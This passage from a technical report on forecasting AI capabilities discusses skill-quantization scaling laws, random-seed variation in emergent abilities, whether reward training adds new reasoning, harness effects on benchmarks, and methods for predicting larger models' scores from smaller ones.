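L(n) = a(p_1 + … + p_n) + b(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

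Since all the probabilities add up to 1, this is the same as

L(n) = a + (b − a)(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

For large n, an integral is a good approximation to the remaining sum. The integral of k^(−(α+1)) from n to infinity is n^(−α)/α, so

L(n) ≈ a + [(b − a) / (αζ(α+1))] × n^(−α)

This is a scaling law, with a as the irreducible loss. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, so the reducible loss falls with model size by the same exponent, α. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, n grows only as D^(1/(α+1)), where D is the amount of data, because each new skill is rarer than the last. The reducible loss then falls as D^(−α/(α+1)), a smaller exponent than for model size.

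To check that this can happen, Michaud and colleagues built a task from 500 small puzzles, some far more common than others. In each, the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. Its performance on every puzzle plateaued and then improved sharply, roughly in order from the most common puzzle to the rarest, and the average loss followed the predicted curve.

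Real language fits the theory less neatly. In Pythia models, loss followed a power law in model size with an exponent of about 0.083, excluding the largest model, which was off the trend. Loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but loss on most tokens fell at several sizes. The theory can explain this if most predictions draw on many skills. Michaud and colleagues admit that it might be simpler to conclude that learning is smooth.

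They also tried to find the skills themselves, by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which parameters mattered for predicting them. Some groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. The theory predicts that group sizes fall off with an exponent of −1.08, and they measured about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This test is too imprecise to be much evidence for or against the theory, because α is the size of the exponent minus 1, so a small change in the exponent changes α a lot. Halving the reducible loss takes about 18 times as many skills at the measured α of 0.24, and about 4,200 times as many at the predicted 0.083.

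*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also reports that the quantization model predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with training time. An alternative model, in which skills are learned one after another like falling dominoes and each takes about equally long, predicts this speed better but also conflicts with some of the data.

If the theory is even roughly right, a task that relies on one skill, or on several of similar frequency, should improve suddenly, while a task whose skills range from common to rare should improve gradually. Researchers could then forecast an ability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. This is easy to estimate for the 500 puzzles, but nobody yet has a good way to estimate it for an ability like planning a software project.

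### Training the same model again

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025, revised February 2026) examines what happens when researchers repeat a training run with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's starting parameters and the order of its data. The researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each model size, they used 200 seeds for addition and 250 for a second task, counting.

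At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with some networks able to handle the longer numbers and others, identical except for the random seed, mostly failing. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy and the average score of those runs both rose gradually.

A hypothetical example shows how this affects an ordinary scaling chart. Suppose the chance of success rises gradually across four model sizes, from 10% to 30%, 60% and 90%, and a developer trains one model of each size. There is a 71% chance that the chart will show a single jump from failure to success, with luck determining whether it comes at the second, third or fourth size. There is a further 25% chance that the ability will appear at one size and be missing at a larger one.

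The smoothness has one important exception. No two-layer addition network learned to handle the longer numbers well, but a cluster of three-layer runs did. One-layer counting networks also failed on longer sequences at every width the researchers tried, despite near-perfect results at the lengths in their training data. Some abilities therefore seem to require a minimum network size, but that minimum can be well below the size at which most runs succeed. Someone who did only one run at each size would probably overestimate it.

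The clusters remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer. The counting task also produced a U-shaped curve like those in the inverse-scaling contest. As the networks got wider, average accuracy fell and then recovered because the proportion of successful runs dipped, even though the successful runs themselves kept getting better.

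Repeating the full pretraining of a large language model 80 times would cost too much, so the researchers started from two finished Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the final attention layer and the output stage with random values, then trained the models further on news text mixed with MMLU questions, using 80 seeds. When 10% of the text was MMLU, some runs of the smaller model scored near 0% on MMLU and the rest scored 25% or above. Every run of the larger model scored around 25% or above.

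But guessing scores 25% on MMLU, and the runs near 0% had not learned to answer with one of the four letters. The split therefore mostly reflects whether a run had learned the answer format. Because of this, and because the runs shared nearly all of their original pretraining, the result is weak evidence about how knowledge or reasoning emerges.

In an experiment on grammar, small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit both the correct rule and a simpler one, "move the first auxiliary verb". The simpler rule turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Most models with three layers scored around 70% and applied neither rule consistently. Using six layers made the models more consistent, but not always correct. Most scored 100%, and some scored 0% because they had settled on the wrong rule.

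Baherwani and colleagues extend this to the timing of abilities by examining ten complete pretraining runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared at a different point in each run. Some of the smaller models never acquired it, while all ten runs did at both 160 and 410 million parameters, and larger models acquired it earlier on average. This suggests that some abilities appear only above a certain size because larger models are more likely to form the necessary circuit within the same number of training steps.

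### How far this carries to frontier models

The largest models in the Pythia comparison have less than a four-hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, and GPT-3 is an old model. Several of the effects also depend on conditions that frontier training may not share. Nanda's network was trained on fewer than 4,000 examples, each repeated tens of thousands of times, whereas pretraining uses most of its text only a few times. Grokking might still occur for rare skills that appear in only a handful of a large model's training documents, but this is a guess. None of these experiments included the reinforcement learning that current models go through after pretraining.

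In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the insides of larger trained models, including Llama-3.1 70B, which has 70 billion parameters. In one task, the model saw pairs of descriptions and words and had to name a new thing from its description. The researchers identified a shared structure in the model's middle and late layers and showed by intervening in it that the answers depended on it. They caution that earlier findings about circuits come mainly from simple or artificial tasks and may not generalise. Because they studied models after training, their results do not show whether the structure formed gradually or in a jump.

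The results on random seeds probably apply best to frontier models, because frontier developers also normally have only one full run at each size. If larger models keep acquiring a given ability earlier and more reliably, as the Pythia models did, luck should matter little for abilities that smaller models already have. It would matter most for abilities that the newest model can only just learn, which are the ones forecasters most want to predict.

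## What experiments after pretraining show about adding abilities

Much of the recent growth in AI capabilities comes from what developers do with a model after pretraining. They train it further by rewarding correct answers, let it compute for longer before it answers, and build better harnesses around it. Researchers disagree most about reward training. Some think it gives models new abilities, while others think it only makes existing ones more reliable. If the second group is right, developers could estimate what a model will be able to do after reward training by giving the base model (the model fresh from pretraining) enough attempts at each problem.

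### Attempt, check, reward, update

In reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, the model makes several attempts at a problem, usually writing out its reasoning before answering. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The program usually ignores the reasoning, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound argument. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the rewarded attempts more probable and the others less so, and the process repeats with new problems.

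GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares attempts at the same problem with each other. Each attempt's weight in the update is

A = (r − m)/s

where r is the attempt's reward, m is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For 16 attempts at one problem, this gives:

| Correct attempts | Weight of each correct attempt | Weight of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
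| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

A rare success has a large effect, but if every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that every attempt is likely to fail on problems beyond a model's current reach. If a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, about 15% of groups of 16 attempts will contain a success. At 0.01%, only about one group in 600 will.

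Developers have quickly increased the compute they use for reward training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reward training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, took only 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. Compute for reward training rose more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to its successor, o3.

### What many attempts reveal

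*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reward training on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better when each model had one attempt at a problem, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the original version of a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than the trained version when both had 128 attempts at each.

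For example, suppose a benchmark has 60 easy problems and 40 hard ones. The base model solves each easy problem on 30% of attempts and each hard one on 2%. Training raises the success rate on easy problems to 90% but lowers it on hard ones to 0.2%, because the model now more often uses methods that suit the easy problems.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model's pass@k | Trained model's pass@k |
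|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 54% |
| 16 | 71% | 61% |
| 128 | 97% | 69% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 95% |

The trained model is much better for someone who wants one answer, but the base model can solve more of the problems if given many attempts. Yue and colleagues saw this trade-off develop during training. In one run, the average success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

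Some of the base models' successes after many attempts could be lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME, a mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to problems that the models rarely solved. For the base model, they found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K and for five of six in the AIME. The programming results showed the same pattern, even though guesses would hardly ever pass the tests.

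This is good evidence that the reward training in these experiments mostly made models succeed more often on problems the base model could already sometimes solve. The evidence that it never produced new reasoning is weaker. It rests partly on the probabilities the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions, which the researchers measured on only two problems.

It is also hard to say when an ability is "new", because a language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so no solution is ever strictly absent. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on a problem from one in 10,000 to one in 100. Its pass@1,024 then rises from about 10% to nearly 100%. The model has only become more likely to do something it could already do, but people who can't make thousands of attempts would reasonably call this a new ability.

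### Where training widens the range

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found both effects after training models on mathematics. The most common result, which Yue and colleagues had also reported, was a higher pass@1 and a lower pass@1,024. But on BoxNet, which the base model very rarely solved, Qwen3-14B's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1,024 from 34% to 51%. Training seems to widen the range of problems a model can solve mainly where the base model does badly, which is also where there is most room for improvement.

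Cheng and colleagues also had a language model classify the strategies in the solutions. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for the base model. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Those strategies may not be new, because 16 answers can easily miss a strategy that the base model uses rarely. A strategy used in 5% of the base model's answers would be absent from about 44% of such samples.

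Longer training may matter too. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training would change their result. According to Khatri and colleagues' summary of *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mix of reasoning tasks and reported solution strategies beyond those of the base model.

A few worked examples can also help a model solve problems on which all its attempts had failed. Cai and colleagues used up to 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of what each model could solve, showed it a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and then applied reward training. After three such rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points above that of the base models, whereas ordinary reward training lowered it by half a point. Some of the gain is due to the teacher, since Yue and colleagues had already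 found that training on a stronger model's solutions (distillation) widens the range of problems a model can solve.

### Learning to combine known skills

To tell a new ability from an old one, researchers need tasks that pretraining can't have covered. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) made up functions that change strings of letters. They taught a model to predict the output of each function, then tested whether it could apply one function to the output of another.

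The model learned to combine functions when reward training included simple combinations, but not when it covered only single functions. After training on combinations, the model could also handle longer chains than any it had trained on. The skill carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Training the model to predict the next token on the same data had none of these effects. Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier negative results came from tasks on which base models already did well when given many attempts, which left little room for improvement.

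Other experiments also suggest that practising skills separately is not enough to learn to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on each of two mathematical skills after reward training, but almost always failed on problems that needed both. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined problems in pairs, so that solving the second required the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs scored 69% on chains of three problems, compared with 40% when trained on the original problems.

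Results conflict on whether reward training can teach a model to combine skills without earlier training on combinations. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models trained on chains of three to five problems improved only if earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two, even though they already had the separate skills. The other models may have failed to improve because almost none of their attempts succeeded, which left the algorithm very little to reward. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes a five-step chain on only 0.24% of attempts. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this explanation. On chains of four string functions, a model that went straight to reward training stayed below 3% accuracy. Another model reached about 40% after a warm-up on worked combinations, and reward training then raised its accuracy to about 50%.

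### An experiment that controls the pretraining too

Yuan and colleagues began with a model already trained on a huge amount of text, which may have taught it something about combining operations in general. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this by training a small transformer from scratch on strings and fixed rules for rewriting them. If the rules let "ae" become "c" and "bc" become "a", then "bae" can become "bc" and then "a". In pretraining, the model saw only single steps like these.

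In the reward stage, the model had to shrink a long string to one target letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, working one step at a time took too many tokens, so the model needed shortcuts, such as going directly from "bae" to "a". At the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems, with 1,024 attempts at each problem. After reward training, it solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts.

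Because Abdulsalam and colleagues knew every rule, they could check each step, not just the final letter. The trained model first got better at single steps, then discovered valid shortcuts and reused them on other problems. They trained another model only to imitate its own successful attempts. It improved faster at first but levelled off, and most of its shortcuts were invalid. A successful attempt can contain a bad step, which imitation also copies. GRPO also uses failed attempts, so it discourages steps that occur more often in them than in successful ones.

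Pretraining still mattered, because reward training built the shortcuts from parts that pretraining had supplied. Models pretrained mostly on single shrinking steps, and seldom on several in a row, never reliably developed shortcuts.

The researchers repeated the main test with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logic circuits. They tested it on 40 problems at each of four levels where step-by-step solutions were too long. After reward training, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them within 16 attempts. Before the training, it rarely solved any in 1,024 attempts. The trained model also learned a shortcut that no training problem had required, and applied it correctly in seven of nine circuits.

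The main weakness of this design is that the problems were hard because of a length limit. With more room, the base model might have solved some of them one step at a time. In that case, training gave it a faster method but did not increase the range of problems it could solve. This is still the clearest evidence that reward training can build procedures that a base model almost never produces. Together with the earlier results, it suggests that both sides of the dispute are partly right. Reward training mostly makes known methods reliable on problems the model can already solve occasionally, but it can also assemble new methods when the model already has the parts and some attempts succeed.

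### More computation at answer time

A developer can also improve answers without changing the model, by letting it compute for longer. The model can write a longer chain of reasoning or make several separate attempts. The benefit of extra attempts depends on the method for choosing among the answers. With a reliable checker, the success rate is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct.

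Without an automatic checker, a common method is to sample many answers and take the most frequent one. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and no wrong answer more than 10% of the time, a vote over many attempts will almost always be right. But if one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, the vote will almost always pick it, and more attempts make this more likely. So automatic checks are valuable when a model is in use as well as during training.

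Longer reasoning and reward training reinforce each other. When Khatri and colleagues raised a model's output limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, training was slower at first but reached a higher final level of performance. Because the two interact, it is hard to tell how much recent progress came from better models and how much from longer answers. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the philosopher Toby Ord has argued that it came mainly from the growth in computation at answer time, but this is disputed.

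### The same model in two harnesses

Results on the ARC-AGI-3 test show how much a harness can matter. The test puts an AI system into unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When it came out in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5%. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness. On the same day, it scored 99.9% in a harness with context-management features that OpenAI had designed.

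Context management determines which parts of a long history remain in the model's prompt. If the harness drops a useful observation, the model may repeat a mistake or fail to work out a rule. The lower score therefore probably reflects poor access to the history as well as any weakness in Astra's reasoning.

Doing these tasks takes both the model and the harness. The harness alone would make no progress, and Astra alone can't act in the environment. Since a capability assumes proper equipment, 99.9% is the better estimate of Astra's capability on this test. The standard harness is fairer for comparing Astra with other models because it gives them all the same equipment. OpenAI's features are a general improvement if they also help on other kinds of long tasks. If they help only here, the higher score is weak evidence of how Astra would perform on anything else.

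Changing the harness can make a benchmark record jump without any new training, but the effect is not always this large. METR's change of harness had only a modest effect on time horizons.

### How returns to reward training scale

Pretraining loss falls along a power law, but success rates can't rise above 100%, so Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to reward training:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

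R(C) is the success rate after training with compute C, R₀ is the starting rate, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B = 2, the model has made 20% of its gain at half of C_mid, 50% at C_mid, 80% at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid. Doubling compute therefore raises the success rate a lot in the middle of the curve but only a little near the end.

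To test the formula, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. Developers can use such predictions to drop an unpromising method early. But this is a modest test of forecasting, because it covers only one doubling of compute and uses held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. Cheng and colleagues found that how reliable such predictions are depends on the training mixture and the subject of the test.

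The ceiling depends on the model and training method. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and passed the smaller model's results with a sixth of the compute for reward training. A flattening curve therefore doesn't show that reward training in general has reached its limit, although developers may run short of compute to expand it.

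### Which abilities should improve first

If reward training drives much of the progress, the next abilities to improve should be those that models already manage occasionally and that programs can check easily. Reward training needs some successful attempts to reinforce and a way to pick them out from thousands of others.

Forecasters can measure the second condition. In one of Yue and colleagues' tests, the trained models' success rate on a single attempt was more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256, the share of problems that the base model solved at least once in 256 attempts. A model could improve a great deal by closing that gap, without solving any kind of problem that the base model couldn't. The way a task combines skills also affects how early models master it. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied a number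 puzzle in which a model must build an expression that equals a target. Models mastered expressions that split evenly into shallow parts before they mastered those with long, lopsided chains.

The public record is consistent with checks being important. Mathematics and programming have improved quickly, while METR found models weaker on work that calls for judgment. *SARL* (2026) describes a "bottleneck of verifiability" on tasks with no clear right answer. But developers also have commercial reasons to work on programming, and plenty of training material for both subjects, so we can't tell from this record how much of the faster progress comes from checking. Cheng and colleagues' experiments are better evidence. Training on mathematics consistently improved mathematics, and adding 5,000 programming problems improved programming.

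The same training had unpredictable effects on other tasks. When Qwen and Gemma models were trained on identical mathematical problems, one often improved on a task where the other got worse. Cheng and colleagues suggest that training strengthens certain strategies, which help on new tasks that need them and hurt when they displace the strategies a task does need. This would also explain why Yuan and colleagues saw transfer between tasks that both rewarded combining known steps.

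Transfer was weakest where a problem required a new approach. In *OMEGA*, accuracy on such problems stayed near zero after reward training in most settings. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. The model learned to combine skills it had practised separately, but its accuracy stayed near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion. It had only 4 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger models with far more training.

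Nobody yet knows how far reward training improves work that no program can check, such as choosing a research question or judging an argument. Nearly all the transfer experiments use target tasks with definite answers, because those are easy to score.

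## How well tests on smaller models predict larger ones

A training run for a leading model is too expensive to repeat, so developers first train small models and extrapolate from them. Extrapolation works well for loss. Test scores are harder to predict, and the longest successful extrapolation was for problems that the small models could already sometimes solve. When every small model still scores at chance, researchers have made successful predictions only for models trained with up to about four times as much compute.

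### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI made two predictions about GPT-4 from much smaller models trained in the same way. One was GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted a scaling law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction, made shortly after the run began and without any partial results, was very accurate.

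The other prediction was for HumanEval, the coding benchmark. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that pass the tests. OpenAI found that, roughly,

average of −ln(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where C is training compute and α and k are positive constants. Suppose k is 0.1 and a small model has a typical (geometric mean) pass rate of 5%, so that the left side is 3.0. A thousand times the compute multiplies this by 1,000^(−0.1), or 0.5. The result is 1.5, which corresponds to a pass rate of 22%.

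OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. It based the predictions on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were almost as good. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

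A thousandfold extrapolation is impressive, but OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in many attempts, because the formula uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined at zero. OpenAI therefore predicted how much more reliably GPT-4 would solve problems that much smaller models could already sometimes solve. It gives no such predictions for other benchmarks, so outsiders can't tell whether HumanEval was typical.

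OpenAI gives Hindsight Neglect, a task from the inverse-scaling contest, as its example of an ability that remained hard to predict. The model has to judge whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds. In the worked examples, good bets win and bad bets lose, but in the question a good bet loses or a bad one wins. For instance, someone takes a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $20, and wins, but the correct answer is that they were wrong to take it. According to van Duijn and colleagues, models started near chance on this task and fell below it at around 10^22 FLOP.

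GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have got even the direction wrong. The task has since become easy. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested the reasoning models Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, and most of them got nearly every question right.

### From compute to loss to accuracy

Many tests have no equivalent of HumanEval's pass rate, so researchers often predict accuracy in two steps. They first predict the larger model's loss from its size and amount of training data, then convert that loss into accuracy using a second curve, also fitted to small models.

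Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used this method to predict the scores of two models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used the loss on the task's own answers, not on general text. Their predictions were off by 3.8 percentage points on average for the smaller model and 4.2 for the larger. When they skipped the loss and predicted accuracy directly from model size and data, the average error was over 30 points.

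On four tasks, including MMLU, the two-step predictions were within 2 points. On both versions of ARC, a set of school science questions, the first step overestimated the loss and the final prediction underestimated accuracy. Overestimating the loss lowers the predicted accuracy even if the second curve is perfect.

How much an error in the loss matters depends on where the model is on that second curve. Here are two invented curves for a test with four options per question:

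| Loss | Accuracy on curve A | Accuracy on curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 25.2% | 25.0% |
| 1.5 | 25.5% | 25.1% |
| 1.0 | 62.5% | 33.9% |
| 0.9 | 79.8% | 45.2% |

On curve A, an error of 0.1 in the loss changes the prediction by 0.3 points at the top of the table and by 17 points at the bottom. The table also shows how the second step can fail. If all the small models have losses of 1.5 or more, the two curves differ by less than half a point, while chance alone moves a score on 1,000 questions by more than a point. A researcher couldn't tell which curve was right, although the curves predict very different scores for a larger model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that scores are especially hard to forecast before they reach the steep part of the curve.

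The first step is more dependable, but it takes more care than researchers usually give it. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. The result depended mostly on how thoroughly they had tuned the training settings, such as the learning rate. When they tried 4 combinations of settings per model size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 it was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models need this much tuning because few settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

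Even well-tuned laws become unreliable far beyond the data, mainly because small models say little about the irreducible loss. The two laws

L = 1 + 2C^(−0.15) and L = 0.5 + 2.5C^(−0.111)

differ by at most about 0.02 when C is between 1 and 100. When C is a million, they differ by 0.21. Lourie, Cho and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared two transformer designs. One design did better at every size in their comparison. But if they let each design have its own irreducible loss, the extrapolated curves eventually crossed and the other design won. If they assumed the same irreducible loss for both, the curves didn't cross.

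### Pooling other developers' models

Most public model families contain only three to five sizes, too few to fit a scaling law reliably. Pooling families would help, but the same compute produces more ability in some than in others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) avoided this problem in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* by comparing models on benchmark scores instead of compute.

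"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks and reduced them to three dimensions, which together explained about 97% of the variation. The first, general ability, explained nearly 80% on its own. The second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming. Within each family, general ability rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute, but the slope and starting level differed between families.

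To predict a new task, they fitted

accuracy = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

where S₁ to S₃ are a model's positions on the three dimensions and the other constants come from the models that have taken the test. For example, if β₃ is large, a model that is good at programming should do well on the task even if its general ability is modest.

For most tasks, Ruan and colleagues fitted the formula to the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama-2 7B and tested it on the other 30. It predicted the stronger models' scores well on four BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, and much better than compute did. On the two arithmetic tasks, they had to lower the compute limit to a quarter of that level, because too many of the weaker models already had near-perfect scores. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models,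 including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions held up, which is better evidence than a fit to models whose scores were already known.

The formula also accurately predicted GPT-4's results on two collections of agent tasks when it was fitted only to the results of much weaker models. Programming ability carried a lot of weight in both predictions.

However, the formula's inputs are the new model's own scores on the eight ordinary benchmarks. This was the only way to use the formula for GPT-4, which has no published compute figure. A tester can use the method to estimate what a finished model will probably score on an expensive test they haven't run yet. To predict the scores of a model that doesn't exist yet, a developer first has to extrapolate its position on the three dimensions from compute, and so again faces the problem of having only a few sizes per family.

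The three dimensions may not be the best ones to extrapolate along either, because Kearns improved on this scaling-law approach when predicting performance on unseen tasks.

### Bringing a threshold forward

None of this helps much if every available model still scores at chance. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict when larger models would rise above chance on such a task. They found that fine-tuning models on the task lowers the level of capability at which they begin to succeed, and that more fine-tuning examples lower it further.

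They describe performance as flat until the pretraining loss L falls to a threshold E, and then rising in a straight line:

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the score from guessing and A is the slope. The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k(log D)^a + c

They measure how the threshold moves as they reduce D, then extend the curve down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. This gives the loss at which a model without fine-tuning should begin to succeed.

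Snell and colleagues fitted the curve to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and compared the result with models of 7 and 13 billion. They counted a prediction as successful if it was within 0.1 of the true threshold in loss. With all the checkpoints, they succeeded on all four tasks. They then removed the most advanced checkpoints to see how far ahead they could predict:

| Task | Furthest successful prediction, in training compute |
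|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

Predictions from earlier checkpoints were generally inaccurate. Even on the tasks it predicted better, the method could not have predicted performance across the roughly eightfold increase in compute from GPT-3 to PaLM.

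A tolerance of 0.1 in loss is also generous, because a slightly larger difference can mean a model more than four times the size. Snell and colleagues applied the method to APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16%. They predicted a threshold 0.15 below that model's loss, and estimated that a Llama 2 model would need about 325 billion parameters to reach it. Nobody can check the prediction, because no Llama 2 model of that size exists.

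The four successes have another weakness. The larger models already existed, and the researchers compared different formulas on the same four tasks, so the formula they preferred may predict performance on a fifth task less accurately.

It is also unclear why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It may speed up a change that pretraining would have produced later, or it may bring out an ability the model already has. Snell and colleagues expect the method to work less well for agents because their tasks combine many skills, and fine-tuning on limited data may not improve all of them.

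### How wrong answers spoil a prediction

Multiple-choice tests have their own source of unpredictability, although they look easier to predict than open-ended ones. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces it to the way the score is calculated, which depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. The tester rescales the probabilities of all the options so that they add up to 1, and counts the answer as right if the correct option has the highest probability.

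Suppose four models of increasing size answer the same question, to which the correct answer is A:

| Model | A | B | C | D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 | right |
| Second | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.10 | wrong |
| Third | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | wrong |
| Largest | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 | right |

The probability of the correct answer rises by the same amount each time, yet the result goes from right to wrong and back. If the third model had spread its remaining 0.60 evenly over the three wrong options, giving each 0.20, it would have answered correctly with the same 0.40 on A. With four options, a model is always right if the correct one has a probability above 0.5 and always wrong if it has less than 0.25. In between, the result depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options.

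Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effect in five model families on twelve benchmarks. On the harder version of ARC, the raw probability of the correct answer was strongly correlated with training compute for about 90% of the questions. After rescaling, this was true of only about 40%. Larger models often give more probability to both the correct option and the wrong ones. For example, if a model's probability of writing the correct option rises from 1% to 2%, while its probability of writing the main wrong option rises from 1% to 4%, the correct option is twice as probable as before but now only half as probable as the wrong one.

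Converting the rescaled probabilities to right or wrong weakened the correlation further. Using the Brier score, the continuous measure that had removed some of the jumps in the "Mirage" paper, did not restore the correlation. So a smooth metric can remove a jump from a chart without making the next score easier to predict.

One possible remedy is to forecast the probability of each wrong option on every question. This may be feasible because the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, but the probabilities of the wrong options can vary by several orders of magnitude even when the right option's probability is the same. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these variations don't simply cancel out over a whole test. Some forecasts can still be accurate, since Bhagia and colleagues predicted scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, to within 2 points.

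### How often a simple law fits

Successful forecasts on a few benchmarks don't show how predictable a typical task is. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) presents a law that relates a model's loss to its average performance across tasks, but leaves predicting individual tasks to future work. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examines the tasks in the same data one by one.

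Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) improved along a simple curve. On the others, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, was noisy, showed no trend, or rose along an S-shaped curve that is hard to extrapolate. Average performance can still improve smoothly, because irregularities in different tasks partly cancel. A smooth average helps predict whether a model will be better overall, but not whether it will have a particular ability.

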